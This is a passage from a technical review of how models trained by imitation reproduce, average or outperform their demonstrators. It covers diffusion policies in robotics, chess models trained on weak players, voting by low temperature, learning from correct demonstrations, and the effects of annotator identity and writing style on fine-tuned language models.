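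Zhang and colleagues' networks failed in the opposite way, producing good actions but from only one mode. The theorem allows that outcome but doesn't explain why training led to it in Push-T, which has two modes, and not in the navigation tasks, which have 16. Perhaps the navigation routes are further apart relative to the noise and so overlap less, but neither paper tests this.

### Data sets with one action per situation

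Datres and colleagues also estimated how many modes robot demonstrations contain. For each recorded state, they gathered the action chunks that other demonstrations contained for nearby states, allowed for differences between those states, and counted the clusters. On their own navigation tasks the method recovered the true numbers almost exactly. On robot data it gave these averages:

| Demonstrations | Modes, next 10 actions | Modes, next 30 actions |
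|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.068 | 1.005 |
| LIBERO | 1.014 | 1.027 |
| Meta-World | 1.037 | 1.067 |
| Block pushing | 1.136 | 1.164 |
| Kitchen | 1.143 | 1.231 |
| Tissue grasping (real robot) | 1.468 | 2.267 |

The first five are standard simulated benchmarks and contain little multimodality. However, an average over all states can hide the few that offer a real choice. If one state in 20 offered two modes, the average would be only 1.05 modes, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately started their policies in such a state. In the tissue task, which the researchers designed to have two modes, a regression policy averaged them and never succeeded, while a latent-variable policy that had collapsed to one mode succeeded 85% of the time.

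Engineers usually build data sets in a way that makes a demonstrator's multimodality hard to learn. They record whole episodes and pair each moment with the chunk of actions that followed, so a situation that never recurs exactly comes with only one chunk. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* that such data fit two explanations equally well. The demonstrator may choose among several modes in every situation, or may have one mode per situation and switch abruptly between neighbouring situations.

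Diffusion policies trained on sparse data tend to learn the abrupt switches. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) proposes that they work much like a lookup table, finding the training image closest to the current one and replaying the actions recorded with it. Even when given a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy produced an action sequence from its training data.

Chew Chia and colleagues tested the effect of recording more actions per situation. Their artificial demonstrator chose evenly among four modes, and every data set had 1,000 examples, made up of 1,000 situations with one action each, 100 with ten, or 10 with a hundred. All three policies largely memorised their data. With one action per situation, the policy's valid actions fell in a single mode in each situation it had trained on, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 hardly helped. With a hundred actions per situation,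 it used all four modes about equally. An inequality explains why memorising makes the recorded actions so important:

$$\big|W(\pi_\theta,\pi_E)-W(\hat P_k,\pi_E)\big|\ \le\ W(\pi_\theta,\hat P_k)$$

$W$ is the distance between two distributions, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator, and $\hat P_k$ is the $k$ actions recorded for that situation. If the policy copies the recorded actions closely, the right-hand side is near zero, so the policy is about as far from the demonstrator as those few actions are.

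The disadvantage of having one action per situation disappeared at 100,000 examples, by which point the policy had stopped memorising and begun to generalise across neighbouring situations. Many robot data sets cover the range of possible images much more sparsely.

In a simulated truck-unloading task, a motion planner chose ten times from the same state at a random tenth of the time steps. In one test state, ten samples from a policy trained on these repeated choices reached three of the four possible grasps, while ten from a policy trained on ordinary episodes all approached the same one. The policy trained on repeated choices also gave much better results when a search procedure picked the best of several proposed actions. Collecting its data took about 30 times as much computing, and a person supplying such data would have to repeat the same decision many times from a restored state.

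### Reasoning backwards from the policy to the data

A policy that always goes left doesn't show that its demonstrators always did. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, every batch contained both directions equally, but most policies used only one. Their computed denoiser matched 174 recorded chunks for a single observation, so a lack of alternative actions can't explain this collapse. Chew Chia and colleagues' experiment shows another way to misjudge a demonstrator, since theirs had four modes but the record of each situation contained only one.

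The single clusters in Pan and colleagues' plots therefore don't establish on their own that the demonstrations had one mode at those points. Datres and colleagues' estimates support that view better because they come from the demonstrations rather than from a trained policy.

Retraining with several random seeds is a simple way to check whether a policy's preference for one direction came from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations clearly favour one direction, every retrained policy should go that way. If the policies go different ways, as they did in Push-T, the preference came from training. Matching results are less informative, because a network that memorises one recorded action per situation would also produce the same result in every run.

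### What carries over to text

An ordinary language model chooses among tokens instead of turning noise into an answer, so it has no noisy versions of "yes" and "no" that could overlap. The mechanism that Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't apply, so their result is not evidence that SFT on balanced answers would cause mode collapse. Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiments suggest that it would not, since enough fine-tuning brought models' answers close to the variety of real respondents' answers.

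A language model usually has no separate code to supply the required information, but the opening words of its answer can supply it by showing which writer's view the model is continuing.

The shortage of second answers carries over most directly to language models, because a supervised fine-tuning set usually has one answer per prompt. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, fine-tuned seven language models on between 1 and 16 randomly chosen responses to each prompt. Log loss on unseen responses fell with every increase in the number of responses, by 0.07 to 0.16 in total. The prompts stayed the same, so more responses also meant more training examples. Keeping the highest-scoring responses instead of random ones gave the least varied outputs.

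In a smaller test, the researchers also varied the prompts:

| Training examples per question | Loss on unseen responses |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one answer | 1.691 |
| One prompt, four different answers | 1.622 |
| Four paraphrased prompts, each with a different answer | 1.616 |
| Four paraphrased prompts with nearly identical answers | 1.630 |

Paraphrased prompts worked as well as repeated ones, as expected if a model pools the answers to similar questions. But four nearly identical answers gave about 80% of the improvement that four different answers gave, so most of the gain in this test came from having more examples or more wordings of the question, and only a small part came from seeing different answers.

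## How good the copy is when demonstrators make mistakes or choose different correct answers

A model that reproduces the mix of its demonstrators' answers copies the wrong ones as faithfully as the right ones. Suppose three annotators answer factual questions, and one is right 90% of the time, one 70% and one 50%. If each writes a third of the data and prompts reach them at random, a model that reproduces this mix will be right 70% of the time, which is worse than the best annotator. More data from the same mix of annotators won't improve the model's accuracy.

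The general proof is short. Let $r(s,a)$ be the score of answer $a$ to prompt $s$, and let $R(\pi)$ be a policy's average score over all prompts. The pool's mixture is a weighted sum of the demonstrators' policies, so its average score is the same weighted sum of their scores:

$$R(\bar p)=\mathbb{E}_s\sum_a\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=\sum_i w_i R(\pi_i)\le\max_i R(\pi_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues assume that each demonstrator contributes an equal share of the demonstrations, but the argument works for any shares that stay the same from prompt to prompt. The model can equal its best demonstrator only if all the demonstrators are equally good.

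The bound applies to whole outputs. Suppose a task has two steps, and one person always gets only the first right while another always gets only the second right, so neither ever succeeds. A model that picked one of them at random to imitate at each step would succeed a quarter of the time. But log loss pushes a model to keep imitating the person it started with, and a model that did so would fail every time.

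### Voting by low temperature

At a temperature near 0, the bound no longer holds, because the model always gives its most likely answer. If it has learned the pool's proportions, that is the most common answer in the demonstrations, so the result is the same as a plurality vote over them.

Take questions with two possible answers and three people who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are right with probability

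$$0.7^3+3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3=0.784$$

If five people are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With eleven people, it is right 92.2% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each person alone. Voting can also lower accuracy. With independent errors, a majority of three people who are each right 40% of the time is right 35.2% of the time.

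With more than two possible answers, the right one can be the most common without being a majority. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this in an appendix, though the numbers here are invented. Suppose two demonstrators each give the right answer 40% of the time, but one gives wrong answer A the other 60% of the time and the other gives wrong answer B. Pooled equally, their answers are 40% right, 30% A and 30% B. A model trained on the pool that picks the most likely answer is always right, although each demonstrator is usually wrong.

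Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model that matches the pool's exact proportions of answers beats its best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the model's most likely answers score higher on average than that demonstrator's answers. So whether voting helps depends on how the demonstrators' errors are distributed.

### Slips and misconceptions

The 78.4% figure applies when each person has a fixed answer to each question, and so would repeat any mistake if asked again. Mistakes can also be slips, which a person makes at random on questions they usually get right. If all three people slip 30% of the time on every question, the right answer makes up 70% of the answers to each one, so a model that picks the most likely answer is always right.

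This works even with a single demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues consider a player who makes the best move some of the time and otherwise picks a legal move at random. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the player picks at random 90% of the time. The best move still has a 13% probability, compared with 3% for each other move, so a model that has learned these probabilities can play perfectly by always choosing the most likely move.

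*Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes a similar "clean-up effect" in early behavioural cloning work with a flight simulator, where the autopilots flew more smoothly than the pilots they copied. Each autopilot was a set of decision trees, which reach an action through a series of questions about the instruments. The team pruned branches that mostly reflected noise in the data. A pruned branch ends in the most common action among the examples that reach it, so the autopilot does what the one pilot it learned from did most often in similar situations. Sammut suggests that this removed actions due to inconsistency and inattention.

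In an experiment that Sammut reviews, Urbančič and Bratko found that a program trained on a person's control of a simulated container crane could outperform that person. The program predicted numbers rather than picking from a list of actions, so it would have averaged out the person's slips, just as averaging removes the small steering errors of drivers who all pass on the left.

*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) reports that researchers had seen the effect occasionally in every task they tried, but that the usual methods did not reliably produce a successful copy, and the copies performed poorly when the task changed. In Bratko's example, a student learned to balance a pole on a moving cart and then used a learning program to copy the skill. After heavy pruning, the copy performed well but used a different method from the student's, reversing the direction of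 its pushes about five times as often.

Voting over one person's actions can't correct a misconception, because that person makes the same mistake every time. Correcting it requires actions from people who don't share it.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where a large pool of players make both kinds of mistake. They trained models with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, each using only data from players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. On these rating scales, a player rated 500 higher than an opponent should score about 95% of the game points.

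The models learned from games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and their results. They were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, well above anyone in their data. At a temperature of 1, neither beat the best players in its data, as the bound predicts. The model limited to 1500 didn't beat the best players in its data at any temperature tested.

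The comparison with human players is indirect because Zhang and colleagues rated each Stockfish level by having it play bots that imitate humans. These ratings have a margin of error of roughly 45 to 60 points, far smaller than the gain of nearly 500 points.

The vote was also on single characters rather than whole moves, because temperature acts on each token and these models wrote one character at a time. If 40% of players advance the same pawn and 60% split evenly among four knight moves, the model writes N, the first character of all four knight moves, even though the pawn move is the most popular move.

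To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the 1000-rated model played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. In each position, they also sampled 100 moves from the model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice |
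|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain of about two percentage points came mostly from a small number of positions, some with gains of more than five points. We would expect this if weak players mostly make reasonable moves but sometimes blunder, each in a different way, because their votes for bad moves would be spread out and the sound move would get the most votes.

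### Why the strongest pool gained nothing

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's result to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. If so, the 1500-rated players would share their remaining errors, and voting couldn't remove them.

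As evidence, they measured the entropy of players' moves in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games. Entropy fell as the rating limit rose, so stronger players agreed more. But agreement on good moves lowers entropy just as much as agreement on bad ones, and the measure leaves out most middlegame positions because they occur only once. The result is therefore little direct evidence that the stronger players shared their mistakes.

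Alternatively, a small network that isn't given the board position may be unable to play above about 1500, whatever data it is trained on. The two models that improved both stopped near that level, even though one had learned from much weaker players. A shared ceiling would explain this and would leave the third model no room to improve. Training a larger model on the same games could help distinguish the two explanations.

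Zhang and colleagues varied the labellers' diversity directly in a simulation. Five artificial labellers sorted points into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule, so their errors were systematic rather than random. A model learned from 10,000 points, each labelled by one of the five, chosen at random. It beat the best labeller when the five rules differed a lot and the temperature was low.

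They also found that several language models answered questions about a supplied text better at lower temperatures. The experiment didn't compare the models with individual writers, so it shows that a low temperature can help, but not that a model outperformed its sources.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu and colleagues call the removal of errors by voting "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They tested all three in their invented world of people and places.

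Denoising requires demonstrators who cover the same subjects and make different errors. In one test, each simulated expert knew only 20% of the facts. With 100 experts, about 20 knew the right answer to a given question, while the other 80 held false beliefs spread randomly over many wrong answers. A model trained on all 100 and sampled at temperature 0 answered more than 80% of questions correctly. If 30 of the experts had shared one false belief about a question, the model would have given that wrong answer instead.

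"Skill selection" can work even when false beliefs are common, if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time on law and 50% on cryptography, and a cryptographer has the opposite record. On a test with equal numbers of questions on each subject, both score 70%. If each writes 80% of their answers in their own field, $0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.5=82\%$ of the pooled answers are right. A model that reproduces this mix of answers at a temperature of 1 also scores 82%, beating both experts. The best-member bound allows this because each expert's share of the answers now depends on the prompt.

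Abreu and colleagues derive a condition for two experts, A and B. Let $r_A(s)$ and $r_B(s)$ be their average scores on prompt $s$. The mixture beats A on that prompt by $P(B\mid s)(r_B-r_A)$ and beats B by $P(A\mid s)(r_A-r_B)$. To beat both overall, the model needs both differences to be positive on average, and adding them gives

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(r_A(s)-r_B(s))(P(A\mid s)-P(B\mid s))\big]>0$$

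In other words, the better expert on a prompt must also tend to be the one who writes about it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were right 80% of the time on cryptography and the cryptographer 85%, with the rest unchanged, the condition would still hold, but the mixture would be right 83% of the time overall and the lawyer 85%.

To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert more knowledge of some than others. Even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts, a model trained on enough experts was almost perfectly accurate. Its accuracy rose as the experts stuck more closely to what they knew. But the experts' errors were still random substitutions, so the experiment didn't test selection against a shared misconception, where it would be most useful. Voting may also have contributed to the model's accuracy.

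"Skill generalisation" means answering questions that nobody in the pool could answer. One expert might know who wrote a novel and another where that writer was born, but neither knows both facts. To say where the novel's author was born, the model has to combine them. In this experiment each expert knew one area and wrote nothing false. The training data included up to 80,000 examples that each combined facts known to a single expert, to show the model what such questions look like.

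With all 80,000, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 answered 34% of questions that needed facts from two experts, even though it knew almost all the individual facts. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%. Training on more varied wordings of the facts raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. Writing out that step, such as naming the author, splits a question that no expert in the pool could answer into two questions that individual experts could answer.

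### When correct answers split the vote

A vote among answers can pick a wrong one when several answers are correct. Suppose 70% of writers answer correctly but divide evenly among five different correct answers, 14% each, and the other 30% all make the same mistake. A model sampled at a temperature of 1 is right 70% of the time. At a temperature near 0 it is always wrong, because the mistake is the most common single answer.

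If every demonstration is correct, a model that exactly matches the distribution of the demonstrators' answers is always right. But learning that distribution may take far more data than learning to give one correct answer. A mathematics problem may have millions of valid written solutions, and a student who asks for help needs only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how much data it takes to learn to give one correct answer.

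The usual analysis makes an assumption about policies. It supposes that the demonstrator's way of choosing answers belongs to a known list $\Pi$. After $m$ demonstrations, the policy on that list with the lowest log loss has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an error rate of at most

$$\frac{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies on the list. With a million candidate policies and $\delta=0.05$, about 10,500 demonstrations guarantee an error rate of 1%. The learned policy also comes close to the demonstrator's proportions.

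Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the true rule for which answers are correct belongs to a known list, and they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. This assumption is weaker because a single rule is compatible with an enormous number of policies. If 100 questions each have two correct answers, there are $2^{100}$ policies that always give the same correct answer to each question, plus those that vary their answers. The assumption also seems more natural for a pool of annotators, who may share a standard of correctness but choose different correct answers.

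Under the weaker assumption, minimising log loss can fail. For example, a project might require every answer to give a measurement, with two candidate rules for which units are correct. The first rule allows only metric units, while the second also allows imperial. The first rule is the true one, so every demonstration uses metric.

If the learner can now choose any policy that obeys either rule, it must use metric on the prompts in its training data to minimise log loss. Its choice of units on new prompts doesn't affect the training loss, so it could use imperial on all of them. With 100,000 equally common prompts and 1,000 demonstrations, a policy with the lowest possible training loss can therefore be wrong on 99% of prompts. Yet a learner that always used metric would make no errors, because metric is correct under both rules.

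One response is to allow only one policy per rule, which chooses uniformly among the answers the rule accepts, but this fails in a different way. Suppose the narrower rule accepts 100 answers, the broader one accepts 101, and they share only one. The broader rule is true, but the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. That answer has probability 1/100 under the narrower rule's policy and 1/101 under the broader rule's, so the wrong rule has the lower log loss however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting policy is right 1% of the time because only one of its 100 answers is correct.

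### A vote over rules instead of answers

Joshi and colleagues' alternative gives every candidate rule a weight, starting at 1, and goes through the demonstrations one at a time:

1. For the next prompt, the learner gives the answer with the most support, meaning the largest total weight of rules that accept it.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer, and deletes every rule that rejects it.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

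In the measurement example, both rules accept metric and only one accepts imperial, so the learner uses metric from the start. Nobody tells the learner whether its answer was right, so doubling gives more weight next time to the rules that rejected that answer, in case it was wrong.

The number of mistakes has a simple limit. The rules that double in weight accept the demonstrator's answer but reject the learner's. The rules that accept the learner's answer but reject the demonstrator's disappear, and together they weigh at least as much, since the learner chose the answer with the most support. The total weight therefore never rises above the number of rules, $N$. The true rule never disappears, because every demonstration is correct, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes,

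$$2^M\le N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le\log_2 N$$

With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many prompts it sees or how many correct answers each prompt has.

To answer new prompts after training, the learner picks a random point in the training sequence and uses the weights from that point. Its expected error rate is at most $\log_2 N/m$, or about 1% with a million rules ($N$) and 2,000 demonstrations ($m$). Without the doubling step, a plain vote among the rules that fit the data so far can need a number of demonstrations roughly proportional to $N$ instead of $\log N$.

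The original method relied on correct demonstrations, since one mistake could delete the true rule. In a revised version of their paper, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights more gently, so that the learner can do nearly as well as a demonstrator who makes mistakes. They acknowledge that Syed and Schapire published a similar method in 2007. The number of demonstrations needed to come within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's score grows as $1/\varepsilon$ if the demonstrator is perfect, and as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$ if not. With an imperfect demonstrator, halving the margin therefore takes up to four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

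### How far this applies to fine-tuning

The measurement example shows what low training loss fails to guarantee, but not what a language model would do. The failing policy treats every prompt separately, while a real model applies what it learns from one prompt to similar ones. After thousands of metric answers, it would almost certainly use metric on the next prompt too. The example with 100 and 101 answers depends on a different restriction, that policies must choose uniformly. An ordinary language model doesn't have this restriction, so it could learn to repeat the demonstrator's answer.

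Both results nevertheless show that fine-tuning relies in practice on the model generalising well to new prompts, which log loss doesn't ensure. How the model generalises depends on its architecture and pretraining. When a new prompt resembles nothing in the data, the training loss gives no reason to prefer a correct answer.

Nobody can run the weighted vote on a full-sized model, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate rule. If each rule were a transformer that judged answers, with a billion parameters of 32 bits each, there could be $2^{32\text{ billion}}$ rules. The number of demonstrations stays manageable because it grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, but the logarithm doesn't reduce the computation. Joshi and colleagues leave open which set of rules a developer should use, how to use the base model's existing knowledge, and whether a practical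 version would beat ordinary fine-tuning.

Their argument does matter for judging a fine-tuned model. If a million users ask what a prime number is, the model can give them all the same correct definition without any loss. Mode collapse relative to the pool is then harmless, but a researcher who measured only variety would count it as a failure.

### When there is no correct answer

A request for career advice has no correct answer that a majority vote could find. If users divide as the ten writers do, a model that follows the majority and always says yes agrees with 60% of them, while a model that says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time agrees with only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ on average. But the model that follows the majority disagrees with the same 40% of users every time. If the same four writers are also in the minority on other questions, their views may never appear in its answers,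 although they wrote 40% of the data.

In a small pool, the result may also depend on who happened to be hired. Suppose 52% of all possible writers would say yes. If ten were hired at random, most would say no about 33% of the time, and they would split evenly another 24% of the time. Hiring one more writer who says no changes the model's answers slightly under mixing, but can reverse all of them under voting.

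Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, analyse a close split of this kind, though in their example one answer is correct. If the demonstrator gives the right answer 52% of the time, a learner that may give only one answer has to work out which is more common. It takes about 2,500 demonstrations for the gap between 52% and an even split to reach twice the standard error. A learner that may give two answers can offer both and needs no demonstrations. They prove that, with imperfect demonstrators, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case must grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the learner gives a single answer, but only as $1/\varepsilon$ if it gives two or more.

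They also consider a stricter test, in which one policy has to do about as well as the demonstrator under every candidate rule at once. They introduce it for cases where several rules are plausible descriptions of good behaviour, but the rules could equally stand for users with different values. The advice case then gives these scores:

| What the model does | Score if yes is right for the user | Score if no is right for the user |
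|---|---|---|
| Copies the pool's proportions | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always says yes | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the case for each | 1 | 1 |

Copying the pool's proportions passes because it scores the same as the pool. Always saying yes fails for everyone who should stay. Giving both answers does best, provided users can tell which one suits them. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that without a clear consensus, a model should give a fuller answer that reflects its uncertainty instead of matching the proportions of some population. But ten letters that each give one firm answer contain no example of such a response, so a developer who wants one has to ask somebody to write it.

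## Who wrote the data: annotator identity and writing style

Most training sets don't record who wrote each example, but the writing often reveals it. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three data sets written by crowd workers. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, they turned a scientific fact into a multiple-choice question, and for CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions linking two everyday concepts.

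A few people wrote much of this material. One way to measure the imbalance is the effective number of annotators,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is annotator $i$'s share of the examples. The sum is the chance that two examples picked at random have the same author. If everyone writes the same amount, $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals the headcount, and it falls toward 1 as one person dominates. The last column of the table uses the shares that Geva and colleagues give for the five most productive annotators and assumes that everyone else wrote equal amounts, which makes it an upper limit.

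| Data set | Examples | Annotators | Written by the top five | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | At most 67 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | At most 10 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | At most 12 |

Geva and colleagues ran three tests with BERT-base, a small language model of the time. First, they put a code identifying its annotator in front of each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two probably aren't. A code like this helps only if annotators differ in how their wording relates to the right answer. One annotator might tend to write shorter wrong options.

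In the second test, the model had to tell from the text alone whether one of the top five annotators had written an example, and if so, which one. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines the share of a person's examples the model finds with how often its guesses are right. A perfect score is 1. Scores for the CommonsenseQA annotators ran from 0.76 to 0.91. The most productive OpenBookQA annotator, who wrote 24% of the questions, scored 0.8, while the MNLI annotators all scored below 0.5. The test doesn't show how the model recognized annotators, and it may have relied on subject matter as much as style.

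The third test used annotators who were absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, the researchers held out five groups of five less productive annotators, one group at a time. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. The difference ranged from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher on CommonsenseQA, and from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher on MNLI.

To test whether models score low on a new annotator only because that person writes hard questions, Geva and colleagues held out each of the top five annotators separately. They then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out annotator's examples into the training set, removing as many others to keep its size constant. If the questions were simply hard, a few more examples should make little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five annotators on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, but hardly at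 all on MNLI, where no small group of annotators dominates.

BERT only had to pick an answer to what the annotators wrote. In SFT, the model is trained to output the annotator's text, so it learns to produce the features that identify the author. Log loss pushes a model to infer which kind of writer it is continuing, and the second test shows that ordinary crowd-written text can contain enough information for that inference. Later researchers have replaced the code with an annotator embedding, a learned list of numbers for each person, but no published study appears to have repeated all three tests on a current language model.

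### Habits that come from the instructions

Annotators may also write alike because they read the same instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the sample questions shown to workers who wrote questions for 14 data sets. On average, 73% of a data set's samples shared one simple word pattern, and about 60% of the questions workers wrote followed it. In the MC-TACO data set, all three sample questions about duration used "how long", as did 88% of the duration questions workers wrote.

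Some of this overlap would have happened anyway. In another dataset, MultiRC, the pattern was "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did". It appeared in 14% of the samples but 38% of the workers' questions, most likely because English speakers often ask questions that way.

Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions from the same instructions with and without the samples. "How long" appeared in 68% of questions about durations when the instructions included samples and 38% when they didn't. For another task, "what is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with samples and 8% without. The experiment is small, but it gives a rough idea of how much of each pattern comes from the samples and how much people would have written without them.

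The results from Geva and colleagues are harder to explain by instructions. If everyone working on a data set saw the same instructions, a habit they all picked up from them can't identify who wrote a question or make one annotator's questions harder for a model trained on the others. Individual habits are the more likely cause, unless the instructions changed partway through or some people followed them more closely. Testing on new annotators won't reveal a habit that came from the instructions if the new annotators read the same ones, because they will pick it up too.

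To measure the effects of the instructions and the writer separately, a researcher could have the same people write under two sets of instructions. Suppose Ann opens 70% of her answers with a summary under the first set and 30% under the second, while Ben does so 60% and 20% of the time. Changing the instructions shifts the rate by 40 percentage points, and changing the writer shifts it by 10.

Larger models may depend less on these patterns, but the evidence is mixed. Parmar and colleagues report that T5, an older Google model, scored lower on questions without the pattern than on questions with it, by 7.1% at its base size and 2.6% at its large size. The first figure includes a data set that they did not test at the large size, and on the six sets they tested at both sizes, the gaps are about 10% and 3%. For BART, another model of that period, the gap was about 10.5% at both sizes. The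 largest of these models had 770 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots in 2026.

A chatbot's developer may want the model to learn the pattern, for example when the guidelines tell writers to answer first and explain afterwards. The habit then comes from whoever wrote the guidelines, who may not have written any of the demonstrations.

### Different vendors, different models

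In their report on Meta's *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) remark that data from different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. They give no figures and don't explain what differed.

*Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues, 2024) does give figures, but for the much narrower task of reading an Amazon review and listing, in short phrases, what the product can be used for. The researchers, two commercial vendors and two OpenAI models each labelled the same 2,000 reviews, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of one small model on each set of labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model trained on the researchers' own labels scored 0.598, the one trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.618, and the two trained on the vendors' labels scored 0.296 and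 0.179.

A good part of the gap comes from how often the labellers found anything to list. The researchers found a use in about 30% of reviews, vendor A in 24% and vendor B in 18%, and the models trained on the vendors' labels also listed fewer uses. But the researchers also wrote the answer key, so the scores partly measure how closely each vendor's reading of the task matched theirs. When several researchers labelled the same reviews, their average agreement was only 0.508. The study shows that the choice of vendor can matter a great deal even when the inputs and the model stay the same, but the labels are too short to show whether models also pick up a vendor's writing style.

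### Making the style consistent

Some developers try to remove differences in style before training. LIMA (2023), an early example, fine-tuned a model on just 1,000 prompts and answers curated for quality and a uniform style. The model performed well for so little data. LIMA proposed that a base model already has the knowledge it needs, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of response. Because the curation made the answers both good and consistent, the result doesn't show how much consistency helped on its own.

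Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, tried to separate them by training on three versions of the answers to the same prompts. The first was what people had written. For the second, a chat model rewrote each person's answer in its own words but kept the content. For the third, the chat model answered from scratch, which made the content more predictable as well as the wording. The researchers fine-tuned Code Llama 7B on 944 programming answers from the website Stack Exchange, and Llama 3 8B on 407 answers from LIMA. These are the results with GPT-3.5 as the chat model:

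| Training answers | Programs correct on first try | Wins against GPT-4 on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 26.6% | 1.9% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 3.6% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 5.7% |

GPT-4 rated the three versions about equally helpful and correct, so Li and colleagues attribute the better results to consistency. In the programming answers, one measure of vocabulary varied a third as much across GPT-3.5's versions as across the human-written ones.

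However, replacing many people with one chat model changes the style itself as well as how much it varies. GPT-3.5 may explain things in a way that is easier to learn from. On the general questions, another chat model picked the winning answers and may have favoured those that sounded like its own. That bias can't explain the programming scores, which come from running the programs. A cleaner test would compare answers from one careful person with the same number of answers from many equally careful people.

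Consistency didn't make up for poor answers. The weaker Llama 2 13B wrote programming answers about as uniform as GPT-3.5's, but many were wrong. The model trained on them got 26.4% of programs right, no better than when it was trained on people's answers.

Li and colleagues built a scoring model, also called SCAR, to pick consistent answers out of a mixed collection. It learns to rank a chat model's own answers above its rewrites of people's answers, and those rewrites above the originals, when both answers in a pair are good enough. From a public mixture of 320,000 examples, they kept the 5,000 with the highest scores. After training on those, OLMo 7B won 5.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, while the released version, trained on the full mixture, won 3.9%. With 2,500 examples, it won 4.1%. For a programming model, cutting the training set from 13,000 examples to 2,500 raised the average score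 from 37.9 to 40.1.

The scoring model learned from GPT-3.5's answers, so it probably selects for sounding like GPT-3.5 as well as for uniformity. Selection can also remove useful variety from the pool. In the experiment on one to five teachers described earlier, students with several teachers did better after reinforcement learning, so a uniform set isn't always the best preparation for further training.

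### How chatbots' writing differs from people's

Readers can often recognise a chatbot's writing, and much of what they recognise appears after pretraining. This would be surprising if fine-tuning simply mixed the styles of hundreds of contractors, because the chatbot's writing should then vary about as much as theirs. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares the original continuations of news articles, college essays, opinion pieces, stories and scientific abstracts with continuations of similar length that base models and their tuned versions wrote from the same openings.

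One measure was how long a run of words in each continuation also appears in a large collection of pre-2023 text. In all five kinds of writing, people's continuations had the longest matches, followed by base models' and then tuned models'. Pangram, a program for detecting AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. The researchers had screened out garbled text from the base models, which made the comparison fairer.

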